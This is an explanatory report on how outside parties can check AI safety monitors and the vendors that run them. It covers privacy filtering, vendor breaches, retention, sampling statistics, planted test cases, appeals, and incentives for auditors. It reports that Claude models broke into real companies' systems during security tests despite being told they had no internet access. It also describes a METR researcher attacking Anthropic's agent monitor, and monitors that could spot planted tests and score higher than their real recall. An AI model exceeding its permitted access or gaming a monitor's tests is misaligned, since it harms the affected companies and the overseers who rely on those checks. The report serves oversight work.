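OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, and in April 2026 it released a version that anyone can use. The model masks private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The model's recall was 98 percent on a standard test after OpenAI corrected errors in the test's labels.

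A recall of 98 percent can still leave a lot behind. Suppose a long conversation contains 20 personal details and the filter has a 2 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so about one such conversation in three would reach the reviewer with a personal detail in it.

The released model can do much worse on unfamiliar text. Its F1 score on one specialized task was 54 percent, and rose to 96 percent after OpenAI trained it on a small amount of similar data. OpenAI uses its own fine-tuned version internally, so neither the test results nor the example gives the error rate in Project Lily.

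OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers. *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) says the tool addresses a real problem but advises caution, especially with legal and medical text. Even if every identifier were masked, the remaining details could reveal who someone is. If a woman writes that she is the only vet on a small island and is about to leave her husband, a neighbor would recognize her without seeing her name.

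### Breaches at two suppliers

In October 2025, the chat service Discord told users that an intruder had got into an outside customer service agent's queue of support requests. SecurityWeek's *Discord Informs Users of Data Breach Involving Customer Support Provider* reported that the breach exposed email addresses, attachments and message contents. According to Fortune (2026), the hackers also got the government IDs that about 70,000 users had sent in to prove their age.

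The victims had contacted either Discord's customer support or its trust and safety team. Some of the exposed messages may therefore have been about abuse or bans, and a monitoring vendor would hold similar messages.

Discord blamed its contractor, 5CA, for a data breach. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* reports that 5CA denied its systems were involved and said it had never handled government IDs for Discord. 5CA said that "human error" might have caused the breach but didn't explain what the error was. When a company and its contractor dispute who lost the data, users have trouble holding either one responsible. A vendor that expects it can shift the blame also has less reason to delete data it doesn't need.

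The breach at Mixpanel, which analyzed how people used OpenAI's website for API customers, was milder. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that Mixpanel discovered an intruder on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI later clarified that the breach also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users and said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

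Mixpanel did not monitor conversations, and the intruder got none. This is probably the main reason the breach did less harm than Discord's. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other vendors, so a vendor can lose its contract over a leak. A vendor can also expose private text without being hacked, as Gaggle did when it sent schools links that opened pupils' writing without a password.

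### What users are told

Christakis compared the public policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, but did not inspect the companies' internal systems. All five companies promise not to sell users' personal data, but they can share conversations with vendors that store, analyze or review them.

Their policies mention "service providers" or "contractors" but don't specify which of them can read the conversations. Christakis objects that users can't tell who might read their words, or for how long. He does not object to the sharing itself, and he points out that hiring a vendor for a safety audit can protect users.

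Only Google prominently warned users, in Gemini, not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google also disclosed that it may keep a reviewed conversation for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The other three companies did not clearly state a separate retention limit for human-reviewed conversations.

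Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. The company did not answer until after he published his article, when it pointed to a help page. Two days after publication, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and let outside companies review chats without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

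A company may have to tell its users that it shares their conversations with a vendor, even if it masks their names first. According to Constantin, the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them.

Christakis recommends that companies name the kinds of vendors that can read conversations and, where feasible, notify users when a conversation goes to review. Naming the kinds of vendors would be easy. Notifying users would help innocent people challenge a mistake, but it would also warn scammers that someone had noticed them. For now, most users don't know which vendor might hold their conversations, so they can't press it to keep fewer of them.

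### What deletion does to an audit

If a vendor deletes a conversation right after judging it, nobody can recheck the verdict against the text. The vendor might keep its verdict, but without the text it is weak evidence. Anthropic keeps the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years, much longer than it keeps the conversations. The scores can show that a classifier has started flagging more, but not whether those flags were right.

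Masking can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. In OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter, the tool masks a product's launch date in a work email, even though the date identifies nobody. In a threat, a name and a date may be the most important words. Without them, a reviewer may not be able to tell a plan to attack a classmate from a scene in a story.

Failures can also take a long time to discover. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account more than seven months before the attack. If a vendor had handled that case and deleted everything after 30 days, nobody could have checked its decision.

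A vendor with poor results benefits from deleting conversations early, and it can cite privacy as the reason. It could even train its filter on a conversation and then delete both the text and its own verdict. The vendor would keep most of the commercial benefit, and an auditor would have no records to check.

After The New York Times sued OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles, a court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve deleted chats, which it had been erasing within 30 days. That obligation ended on September 26, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to a further demand for 20 million conversations.

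The Times wanted to look for users who had got ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. It said that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymized samples and restricted their use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) argued that people can often be identified from anonymized data. OpenAI's privacy argument was reasonable, but the company also stood to gain if the Times never saw evidence that might help the newspaper's case. A court could presumably order a monitoring vendor to preserve conversations too, so a vendor can't fully guarantee that it will delete them.

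### Keeping less, but enough

A vendor can keep some conversations longer than others. If it handles a million conversations a day and flags 6,190 of them, as in the earlier example, it could keep the flagged ones and a small random sample for two years and delete the rest after a week.

| What the vendor keeps | Conversations stored at any time |
|---|---|
| Everything for two years | 730 million |
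| Everything for seven days | 7 million |
| Flagged conversations for two years | about 4.5 million |
| A random 1 in 1,000 for two years | 730,000 |

The last three rows add up to about 12 million conversations, 98 percent fewer than the first row. A week is a realistic limit for some data. Fortune reports that in a later test with an outside vendor, Discord said the vendor could store users' information for up to seven days.

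At the error rates in the example, the random sample would include about 220 dangerous conversations that the monitor had missed, enough for a rough estimate of recall. If a court or a grieving family asked about a particular unflagged conversation, the sample probably wouldn't include it, because each one would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. The flagged conversations would be among the most sensitive, so a leak could still be very serious.

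The vendor could encrypt the random sample, together with its verdicts, and leave the key with an independent checker. It then couldn't train on those conversations or quietly correct its verdicts before an audit. The checker would need good security, and a court might still order it to decrypt the sample.

Christakis proposes a stricter protection he calls Sealed Mode, a separate space in a chatbot for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would delete conversations held there quickly, not train on them, and log every time an employee opened one. Independent reviewers would periodically check which employees had opened which conversations.

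Sealed Mode would still allow automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, and people could read a conversation after a serious alert. But it would exclude sealed conversations from random quality checks. An auditor could therefore use the alerts to estimate the monitor's precision but not its recall, even though missing a suicide risk is one of the worst mistakes a monitor can make. Letting an independent checker read a very small sample of sealed conversations would weaken the privacy promise but give some idea of how much the monitor missed.

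The vendor could also keep the conversations on the client's premises by installing its filter on the client's servers. If human reviewers elsewhere had to read something, the client could first mask it with Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on the client's machines. For a back-check, a second reviewer could read conversations at the client's office and leave with only the verdicts and counts.

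Special hardware might make the visit unnecessary. Christakis describes Apple and Meta systems that process users' data on servers designed so that the company can't read it. An auditor could perhaps run a second monitor inside such a system and receive only the totals.

These arrangements reduce the number of copies that can leak, but they give the client more control over what a checker sees, which is a serious weakness when the client's own model is under review. They also make it harder for a vendor to use what it learns from an attack on one client to protect the others. Protecting other clients in this way is probably the best reason to let a vendor keep some conversations.

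## Who can check the monitor, and how?

An auditor can check a monitor by reading some of the conversations it didn't flag, but dangerous conversations are rare enough that a small audit will often find none, even if the monitor misses a lot of them. Planted test cases and records of successful appeals take less work, though each reveals only some kinds of mistake. Formal audits have a mixed record. The accounting firm PwC approved Facebook's privacy program after a newspaper had already reported one of its worst failures. By contrast, a nonprofit lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading the private version of the company's risk report.

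### Reading what the monitor passed

In the example of a million conversations, the monitor misses 300 dangerous ones, which lie among about 993,800 that it did not flag. If an auditor reads 1,000 of these, chosen at random, the chance that none is dangerous is

(1 − 300 ÷ 993,800)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

About three in four such audits would find no misses. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 9,900 conversations, which would take nearly 500 hours at three minutes each.

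Finding no misses in a random sample of conversations also doesn't prove that the monitor catches everything. By the statistical rule of three, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of conversations sampled.

| Unflagged conversations read | Chance of finding no misses | Misses still plausible after a clean audit | Recall still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
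| 1,000 | 74% | Up to about 3,000 | As low as 29% |
| 3,000 | 40% | Up to about 990 | As low as 55% |
| 9,900 | 5% | Up to about 300 | As low as 80% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that an independent audit of 1,000 conversations found no misses. Even if the vendor had raised the monitor's threshold, letting 900 dangerous conversations through instead of 300, the audit would still find no misses about 41 percent of the time.

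Estimating recall takes far more reading than finding a single miss. An audit of 100,000 unflagged conversations would find about 30 misses, which would put the monitor's recall between 75 and 86 percent. One person would need two and a half years to read that many conversations. A client could instead have reviewers read 1,000 a day for 100 days, but the combined result would be of little use if the vendor updated the monitor halfway through.

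Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor wrongly calls only one in every 1,000 harmless conversations dangerous, then in an audit of 100,000 conversations she would report about 100 false misses along with the 30 real ones. Somebody therefore has to recheck every miss she reports, or the audit will make the monitor look much worse than it is.

The auditor also needs to choose the sample herself from a complete list of the traffic, because a vendor that draws its own could leave out the languages its filter handles badly. The vendor shouldn't know in advance which conversations she will read, just as Gujarat's pollution auditors couldn't predict a back-check.

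### Looking where danger is likelier

An auditor can find more misses for the same effort by using a form of stratified sampling that concentrates on conversations a second detector marks as suspicious. Suppose the second detector marks 1 percent of the unflagged conversations, about 9,940 of them, and this group contains 200 of the 300 misses. One marked conversation in 50 is dangerous. For a 95 percent chance of finding a miss, the auditor needs to read only about 150 marked conversations, instead of 9,900 unflagged conversations chosen at random.

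To estimate the total, she also has to read some of the unmarked conversations:

estimated misses = N₁ × (m₁ ÷ n₁) + N₂ × (m₂ ÷ n₂)

Here N₁ is the number of marked conversations, n₁ is how many of them she reads and m₁ is how many misses she finds. N₂, n₂ and m₂ are the same counts for the unmarked ones. If she reads 1,000 from each group, she will find about 20 misses among the marked conversations and probably none among the unmarked ones, which gives an estimate of about 200 misses. But about one time in ten she will find a miss among the unmarked conversations, and the estimate will jump to almost 1,200 because that miss counts as nearly 1,000. The marked group gives her a fairly firm minimum, but the number of misses in the unmarked group stays uncertain until she has read a lot of it.

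Wei and colleagues found in a simulation that stratified sampling with trained classifiers can estimate recall efficiently. They cared about cost partly because requiring a company to label huge random samples might interfere disproportionately with its right under EU law to conduct business. They also point out that some platforms already have most of the numbers needed to calculate recall. A company that estimates the share of its posts that break the rules can multiply that share by its total number of posts to estimate how many violations there were. Its recall is the number of violations it removed divided by that estimate.

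The second detector has to catch things that the monitor doesn't, because anything they both miss stays in the unmarked group, where the auditor reads least.

In several security tests, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems, although the instructions said they had no internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test records, and it reported three incidents. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff discovered that the search had missed a set of tests, which included a fourth break-in, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They found the error because they were collecting records to share with METR, which had not caught it.

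The company then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. Finding known cases is a useful test, but there were only four. A search that detected only half of all incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic presumably knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

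### Planting known cases

A tester can get more known cases by writing them instead of searching a million conversations for real ones. She could write 100 conversations in which a user plans violence or a chatbot leaks a customer's data, slip them into live traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, its recall on these cases is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to scans of real bags.

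Planted cases can also test what happens after the monitor flags something. A client can see whether the vendor's reviewer dismissed the case, how long it waited in a queue and whether anyone passed it on. Harmless planted cases, such as a violent scene from a novel, test for false alarms. Someone has to be ready to stop the process, though, before a vendor or a client reports a fictional person to the police.

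The result applies only to the kinds of danger the tester thought of. Plants also stop working if the vendor recognizes them. Invented users may have new accounts and no history, or they may all write in the style of the same language model. If the vendor recognizes a share s of the plants and flags every one of those, while its real recall is r, then

measured recall = s + (1 − s) × r

Suppose a monitor has a real recall of 40 percent but recognizes half of the planted test cases. If it flags all of those and catches 40 percent of the rest, it would score 70 percent. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had done something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only while a test was running.

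A vendor can spoil the test without meaning to. Reviewers who learn what the planted violations look like will tell their colleagues, and if the vendor trains its filter on last month's flagged conversations, it may train on the plants too. The tester therefore needs new plants each time. To check whether the plants are being recognized, she can compare the monitor's score on them with its record on real violations that came to light in some other way, such as through a complaint. If the monitor flagged 95 percent of the plants but only half of those real cases, the plants were probably too easy or too familiar.

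A deployer can plant test cases easily, because the conversations pass through its own product. An outsider can open an account and type threats into a chatbot, but doing so may break the terms of service. She also learns only whether the company bans her, so if it doesn't, she can't tell whether the monitor flagged her messages.

Some testers try to defeat the monitor. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An attack like this can prove that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses something because of it.

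### What successful appeals can prove

An outsider may be able to catch a company missing its own target without reading any conversations. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, 2026) starts from the fact that a platform admits a mistake each time it grants an appeal.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and promises that no more than 3 percent of removals will be wrong. After users appeal, the platform reverses 47,000 removals. At least 4.7 percent were therefore wrong, so the platform missed its target. The true share may be much higher, because many people never appeal.

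As with Anthropic's overturned bans, the people who appeal are too unusual a group to show how many mistakes a platform makes. But the number of reversals still gives a minimum, which remains valid, though lower, if fewer people appeal. It can also show that a platform has exceeded its limit before every appeal is finished. The platform in the example would exceed its 3 percent limit after 30,000 reversals, about 64 percent of the eventual total.

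The argument needs several assumptions:

- Each reversal concerns a different removal from the group of 1,000,000.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence as the first and applied the same rules just as strictly.
- A reversal means that the removal was wrong under the platform's own rules.
- The platform set the target before it saw the results and meant it to apply to this group of removals.

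Some reversals will break the third assumption, for instance because the platform restored a post as a gesture of goodwill. Let ε be the share of reversals that weren't real admissions of error, R the number of reversals, D the number of removals and b the promised limit on errors. The platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R ÷ D > b

With these numbers, the conclusion holds as long as ε is below 36.2 percent (1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000). To dispute it, the platform would have to say that more than a third of the appeals it granted were undeserved. Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely innocent explanation is a bookkeeping problem, in which the platform's records might mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after a software fault. That would also be worth knowing, since a company that can't match its reversals to its removals doesn't really know what its error rate measures.

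Confirmed reports from users put an upper limit on recall in the same way. If the platform removes 1,000,000 posts and users' reports lead it to remove 140,000 more that it had wrongly left up, its recall can't be above 87.7 percent (1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000), even if every removal was correct. This limit holds only if the 1,000,000 includes every violation the platform removed by other means.

The paper shows that comparing the appeals with an audit is much less useful. Suppose an audit estimates that 5 percent of removals are wrong, with an upper limit of 6 percent. Reversals of 4.7 percent fall below that limit. If moderation gets twice as bad, a sound audit will report about 10 percent, and reversals of 9 percent will still fall below its limit. An alarm that compares the two will therefore hardly ever go off, however bad the moderation becomes. When it does, something is probably wrong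 with the audit or the records.

Shared mistakes can also defeat the appeals test, because few appeals succeed if the appeal reviewer misreads a rule the same way the software does. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which picked 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions at random for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back to the board.

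The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are invented. Meta presumably has the two counts needed to run the test on itself, but the paper doesn't report them. Reversals are common enough to be useful. The European Commission says users contested about 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms overturned about 30 percent of them. Those totals combine many companies, so they can't show whether any one company missed a target.

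### When users never learn of the flag

Appeals provide much less data for the test in AI monitoring, because people can appeal only decisions they know about. The monitor in the million-conversation example raises 6,190 flags, and 81 percent of them are wrong. Suppose the vendor had promised that no more than half would be false alarms. The client bans 500 of the flagged users and does nothing visible to the others, who never find out that a stranger may have read their conversations. Even if all 500 appealed and won, the reversals would cover only 8 percent of the flags, so appeals could not show that the vendor had broken its promise.

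Agarwal and colleagues would call this result "uninformative" and object to anyone reporting it as a pass. In their scheme, a platform must set in advance the threshold below which a result counts as uninformative. With the results, it then publishes the number of its decisions that users could appeal, so readers can tell when the test had no chance of finding anything.

Bans and blocked messages are easier for outsiders to check, because the user notices them. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, which suggests that at least about that many were wrong. But the published counts didn't include a target, so they can't show whether Anthropic missed one. Misses are even harder to expose, because users seldom report them.

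A company that knows about the test can also make it useless. It can improve its record by granting fewer appeals, without preventing any wrongful bans. It also controls the size of any audit, and a smaller audit finds less. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want someone outside the company to make these choices in advance.

### Audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an outside firm audit them at least once a year, at their own expense. The platform picks the auditor. The law forbids fees that depend on the result, and it bars firms that have recently sold the platform other services related to what is being audited. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that gets comments or a negative opinion has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's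 recommendations, and it may reject them if it gives reasons.

At least one auditor has been strict with the platform that pays it, though depending on the fee might be expected to make it lenient. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to check the age of everyone who visits its site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

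This is evidence that paid auditors don't always flatter their clients. But it is an easy case, because Pornhub refused in public. An auditor has more room to be lenient about an error rate that only the platform can calculate. The first negative rating also achieved little, at least on this point, since a second one followed.

Scott and Jahangir point out that the audit reports measure companies against the Act's requirements and don't show whether users are safe. The documents are so long and legalistic that the two journalists' publication built an AI tool to search them. Some numbers in the companies' own risk assessments are also hard to interpret. For example, TikTok says it labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it isn't clear what share of the AI-generated videos on the platform that is.

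Another gap is that the Act makes platforms disclose how accurate their automated moderation was without making them state a target beforehand. A platform can even define accuracy as the share of its decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. Appeals could then never contradict the figure, and the platform could improve the figure by rejecting more of them. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets in advance. They admit that a company would be tempted to set itself an easy target, and suggest making it publish the one its own managers use.

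These audits will soon cover AI chatbots. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI must hire an auditor for it. Because the law treats ChatGPT as a search engine, it is unclear how closely the auditor will examine the handling of private conversations or the outside firms that help with it.

### PwC and Facebook's privacy program

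Facebook had already been through years of outside assessment in the United States. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that became final in 2012 required it to have an independent professional assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired PwC to do this.

In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During that period, in December 2015, The Guardian reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later said that the data might have come from as many as 87 million people.

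The audit method helps explain how PwC could miss this. PwC tested whether Facebook's controls worked as Facebook described them, so the program could pass even if no control properly dealt with what outside app developers did with people's data after collecting it. A monitoring vendor could pass an audit the same way if the auditor only confirmed that the vendor followed its own procedures.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that PwC, in its first assessment in 2013, had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how certain business partners handled users' data. PwC still approved the program, and the public version of its report left the finding out.

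In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for assessments. Assessors now have to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers tell them.

### What METR learned from the private version

METR's reviews of Anthropic are unusual because METR can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, a distinction that a pass-or-fail report could not record. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests. Among other problems, Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no."

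In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

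METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing how to get around a monitor could help someone do it. But the public version gave readers too favorable a picture, and they wouldn't have known that if METR hadn't told them. A year earlier, METR had suggested in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was.

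The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they couldn't look for incidents that Anthropic had overlooked, like the break-in it found while collecting records for METR. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers say its comments didn't change their conclusions.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings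 depended on it, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. PwC's readers were not told that the finding on Facebook's partners was missing.

The deeper access didn't make METR more agreeable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

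SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be much of a check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Friendship could bias a reviewer as a fee might, and METR can't make Anthropic fix anything. But its published reviews criticize Anthropic's evidence in some detail, which suggests that it doesn't only say what the company wants to hear.

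Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. They also warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

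All of METR's work here concerns a developer that monitors its own models. No comparable public review seems to exist for a vendor such as Alice or White Circle, so a bank that wants to know how much its filter misses will probably have to plant test cases and count how many get through.

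## Which payments, contracts and laws would give monitors better reasons to report?

The remedy with the best evidence is to stop a company from choosing and paying its own monitor. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but it lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Most other remedies, such as limits on how much of a monitor's income can come from one client, are easy to get around when used alone.

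Under the earlier inequality, a vendor that cares only about money shades its report when

d × V > q × L

where d is how much shading raises the chance of renewal, V is the value of the contract, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss. A remedy has to shrink the left side or enlarge the right. The examples below start from the earlier figures, a $2 million contract, a d of 0.3 and a loss of $10 million.

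### Who chooses and who pays

If an outside body assigns the monitor, a mild report can't help the monitor keep its client, so d falls toward zero. Random assignment was part of the package that cut false reports of compliance in Gujarat by about 80 percent, though the experiment couldn't isolate its effect. It is harder to use for AI filters, which have to work inside the client's product, because a randomly chosen vendor might not know the product or its users' languages. Assignment therefore suits a firm that rechecks a sample of verdicts better than the firm that runs the live filter.

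Somebody also has to keep the list of eligible firms. Developers could lobby to add friendly firms to it, and firms could try to please whoever makes the assignments. The developer would still control much of the access, so it could answer questions from lenient auditors faster than questions from strict ones.

If a pooled fund pays the monitor, the client can't withhold the fee or bargain it down. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may become rubber stamps. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. But they found little evidence about how well these alternatives work, so they recommended research instead of a particular model, and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

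Many of the paper's authors would gain from a rule that made companies buy audits, because their employers include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. But the paper also supports limits that would restrict these employers, and not every author endorsed every claim in it.

Illinois's new law charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs. The state could collect auditors' fees in the same way, but the law doesn't provide for this.

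A fund that pays every monitor the same fee would reward lazy monitors as much as careful ones, so it would also have to pay for back-checks. The fee could also be too low. Many of Gujarat's auditors were skimping on their work when the average fee was well below the cost of a proper audit.

### Long contracts and rotation

A client could promise not to cancel a contract because of bad news. This would protect the vendor until the contract ended but make the renewal worth more. If a $2 million yearly contract became a five-year contract worth $10 million, softening the last report before renewal would be worth $3 million instead of $600,000. The vendor might report honestly for four years and leniently in the fifth. A single fixed term with no renewal would avoid this.

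Guaranteeing the vendor a minimum volume of work would stop the client from punishing it by sending fewer cases. But a long contract can trap a client with a bad monitor, so the client needs to be able to end it if the vendor fails an independent check.

Rotation forces a client to change monitors after a set time. This should interrupt the process Moore and colleagues described, in which a monitor gradually moves toward the client's point of view. A monitor in its last term also has no renewal to protect. But Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another.

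Rotation also loses the old vendor's experience. A new vendor has to learn what normal conversations look like in the client's product, and it may miss more of the dangerous ones at first. If only a few vendors are good enough, clients may just rotate among the same firms.

### Income from one client

Limiting the share of revenue a vendor can earn from one client makes its other business more important. If the vendor would lose all its revenue when caught shading and d is 0.3, shading is profitable only when q is below 4.5 percent (0.3 × 0.15) under a 15 percent limit, or below 3 percent under a 10 percent limit.

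According to Brundage and colleagues, other kinds of auditing often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. They doubt that these thresholds would work for AI, because so few companies develop frontier models, the most capable ones. An auditor that worked only for six developers would get at least one-sixth of its revenue, about 17 percent, from one of them, so it could meet a 15 percent limit only by finding other clients.

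That other work could make a vendor more independent, but the vendor could also use it to game the limit. For example, it might merge with an unrelated business whose income would make its largest client look less important on paper. A strict limit would also shut out any start-up with only one client, so the limit would have to apply gradually.

Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to a developer's future models. A revenue limit would not remove this pressure, which would remain even if a charity paid the evaluators' whole budget.

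### Separating tests from repairs

When a firm sells a client several services, the client can punish it by cancelling any of them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A harsh audit could therefore have cost Andersen more than the audit fee.

Suppose a vendor earns $500,000 from testing a client's system and $4 million from filtering its traffic. If a bad test result puts both contracts at risk, V is $4.5 million, and with d at 0.3 and L at $10 million, shading is profitable when q is below 13.5 percent. If the vendor may sell only testing, V is $500,000 and the threshold falls to 1.5 percent. A ban on selling both would also remove the vendor's incentive to find too many faults before it sells a filter and too few afterwards.

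The ban has a drawback for a firm like Alice, which can use what its testers discover to update its filter quickly. A separate tester would have to pass each new attack on to the filter's maker, and the client would pay two firms to learn its system. Two firms could also get around the ban by agreeing to recommend each other. A client can make this harder by choosing each firm separately and asking both about any referral fees.

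### Paying for confirmed findings

A bonus gives the vendor something to lose if it stays silent. If an honest report earns a bonus of B when a second reviewer confirms the finding, and the chance of confirmation is c, shading is profitable when

d × V > q × L + c × B

In the original example, the left side is $600,000. If q is 1 percent, q × L is $100,000, so the expected bonus must exceed $500,000 for honesty to be more profitable. With an 80 percent chance of confirmation, B must exceed $625,000, almost a third of the contract. But if another remedy has already reduced d to 0.1, a bonus of just over $125,000 is enough. A modest bonus might therefore work only in combination with another remedy.

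A vendor paid per finding could split one fault into ten findings, or hold some findings back until next year. It might also stop looking for faults that take weeks to confirm, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort would predict. Gujarat's bonus avoided some of these problems by paying auditors for accuracy, so an auditor gained nothing by inventing violations. The second reviewer also needs fixed pay that doesn't depend on confirming findings.

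### Inspecting the auditors

The United States took a different approach to accounting after Enron's collapse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing those companies, so inspections raise both q and L. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the partner in charge of an audit hand it over after five years. The audited company still pays the auditor, but its independent board members, instead of its managers, must choose the firm.

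In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect these auditors, while others, including China at the time, did not. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so other differences between the countries are less likely to explain the result, though this was not a randomized experiment.

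Auditors can cheat on inspections as well. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the audit oversight board planned to inspect and then revised their work on those audits. An inspector of AI monitors would have to keep secret which conversations it planned to check.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to back a similar nonprofit for AI auditing. It would set standards, accredit auditors and punish bad ones. It could, for example, have a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. They suggest that it draw money from several sources and have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, because either industry might otherwise capture it.

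Another rule from accounting, requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, would cost little to adopt. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved under this requirement. A signature puts the auditor's own reputation at risk, which matters if an employee would otherwise lose less from a scandal than the firm would. It could also discourage a well-known firm from lending its name to a subcontractor's work.

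### A right, or a duty, to speak

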